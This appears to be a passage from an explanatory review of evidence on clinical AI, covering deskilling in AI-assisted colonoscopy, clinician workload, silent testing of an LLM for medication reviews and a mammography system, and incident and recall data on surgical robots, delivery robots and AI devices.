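*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a Norwegian registry study of 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

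| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. This does not contradict the Polish result, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that loss of skill may fade once the AI is removed. The study was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced group had another year or more of practice between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

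Newer endoscopists may learn from the software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that Polish trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than trainees who had learned without it, but the study compared only six people.

The Penda clinicians also seemed to learn, since they triggered fewer red alerts over time. This may be because Penda's tool commented after clinicians had entered their own decision, so they could see what they had missed, while colonoscopy software marks the polyp as the endoscopist looks for it. No study has tested this explanation. The clinicians may instead have learned mainly to write notes that avoided alerts, since the AI determined whether an alert was needed.

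Even a modest loss of skill could matter where people are the safeguard. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 growths and doctors notice 6 of those 10. If the doctors' unaided detection fell by a fifth, as in Poland, they would notice about 5, and the team would miss 5 growths instead of 4. The hospital would be unlikely to spot the change, because the team would still find 95 of 100 growths instead of 96. If a fault then switched the AI off, doctors who once found 80 growths alone would find only 64. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly worried that human oversight of AI becomes a problem if the overseers put less effort into their own decisions.

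A hospital could detect such a loss by keeping a small random share of cases free of AI, much as the Polish centres did, although those patients would lose any benefit of the AI. In breast screening, a radiologist could instead read a sample of old mammograms with known results, which puts no patient at risk.

### Does AI lighten the work?

Tired clinicians are also less likely to catch a system's errors. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 professionals. Thirteen covered ambient documentation software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. With this software, the pooled odds of burnout were about half what they had been (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.25 to 0.86), and clinicians reported less effort and time pressure.

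This evidence is weaker than it looks because most studies compared volunteers before and after they started using the software, with no comparison group. People who volunteer for a new tool may like it more than their colleagues would. The pooled burnout figure came from three studies, and the effect expected in a new setting ranged from large benefit to large harm.

Studies of software that advises or warns had mixed results, and Bang did not pool them because the tools were too different. A prostate scan program did not change radiologists' workload scores, but reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. In a children's emergency department, average workload rose from 43 to 57 on a 100-point scale after a sepsis alert was introduced. Two other decision tools lowered workload, but clinicians used them only in simulations. Live use may be harder because warnings arrive while staff are treating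 other patients, which simulations usually leave out.

This pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to do the checking. Software that drafts notes takes over a task the doctor already had, while an alert adds something to evaluate. But drafted notes also need checking, and none of the studies measured that burden with a validated questionnaire. A doctor who feels less burdened may be checking efficiently or may have stopped checking.

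In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time came in visits with many alerts, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to them. In the later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because clinicians acted on fewer alerts.

### Testing on real records first

Hospitals can learn some of this before staff rely on a system by running it on real patients' data without letting it affect their care. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave an LLM the coded records of patients in north-west England and asked it to find medication problems and propose remedies. A clinician expert in medication safety then assessed the output for 277 patients, chosen to include many complicated cases.

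The LLM flagged every patient who had a problem (interval 98.2% to 100%) and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who did not. But it identified all the issues and proposed the right remedy in only 46.9% of patients. Errors in contextual judgement outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. The LLM was often overconfident when the record was unclear, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice.

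Given the gap between 100% and 46.9%, the LLM could reasonably choose which patients a pharmacist reviews, but the pharmacist would have to work out the problem and the remedy independently. A pharmacist who took a flag as proof that the rest of the answer was right would make many mistakes. The 100% may also be somewhat too high, because the clinician saw the LLM's answer while judging each patient and could have overlooked problems it had not raised. The records contained no free-text notes, so a system with access to them might judge context better.

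Real records cannot always supply the right answers. Normand and colleagues first hoped to use past medication reviews as a standard, but doctors changed patients' medicines about as often after reviews that recorded a problem (30.8%) as after reviews that recorded none (30.2%).

Silent testing can also reveal technical problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations, followed by a silent run on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flags an image. With the old setting, the system would have flagged the wrong number of women in live use.

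### What goes wrong with surgical and delivery robots

Researchers turn to incident reports for harm that is too rare to appear in these studies. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and injuries involving medical devices to the FDA, and clinicians may report others voluntarily. In 2016 Homa Alemzadeh, Nancy Leveson and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

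Most of the malfunctions were mechanical or electrical. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, instruments gave off electrical sparks in 10.5%, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. In 1,104 cases (10.4%), the team acted as the last safeguard by interrupting the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone the surgery. The real share is probably higher, since a surgeon who removes a broken fragment and continues has also acted as a safeguard. Almost all of these robots only copied the surgeon's hand movements, so the reports provide little evidence about robots that choose their own actions.

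Incident reports do not include the total number of operations, so Alemzadeh and colleagues used separate figures for this to estimate about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic operations. This is a minimum, because hospitals do not report every injury or death. The rate was higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology and urology, but the first group of operations is also more dangerous without a robot.

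Delivery robots are harder to study because machines that carry linen or meals are generally not medical devices, so their accidents need not be reported to the FDA. The best accounts come from observing the robots in use. In 2008 Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi described a hospital where staff on the maternity wards fitted a delivery robot into their routine, while staff on busy medical wards resisted it. On the medical wards it interrupted people and got stuck in crowded, cluttered corridors, so staff had to clear its way. Nobody counted its near-collisions with people. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five software flaws in a widely used hospital delivery robot that could have let an attacker take control of it.

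### Why reports rarely identify the AI as the cause

Incident databases capture device malfunctions better than bad advice. A doctor who follows a plausible but wrong suggestion sees no malfunction and may never learn that the suggestion was wrong. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them, and could not tell in another 148 because the reports contained too little information.

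In 2025 Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported that 60 of 950 AI devices on the FDA's list had been corrected or withdrawn in a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance. This suggests that testing before sale could have caught some of the problems, though early recalls may also mean that makers respond quickly.

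Incident counts from before and after a software change are easy to misread. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI in 2021, compared with eight in the previous three years or so. The reports are unconfirmed and do not include the number of operations, so the AI may have made the system more dangerous, or more surgeons may have used it and reported problems.

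Penda's records were more informative because the tool also ran for a group of clinicians who could not see it, and it stored all its alerts. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten-week study, including one about a death in each group. In the group without the AI, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the hidden tool had raised several red alerts. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This was in the first weeks, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. They judged both deaths potentially preventable. In three other cases, the AI missed the problem as well.

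Without those stored alerts, investigators would probably have recorded the infant's death as a clinician's mistake, and would not have known about a warning that may never have reached the screen. The 12 reports also show how few safety problems staff report. The doctors who rated the notes found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled, while staff reported a safety problem in about one visit in 3,300.
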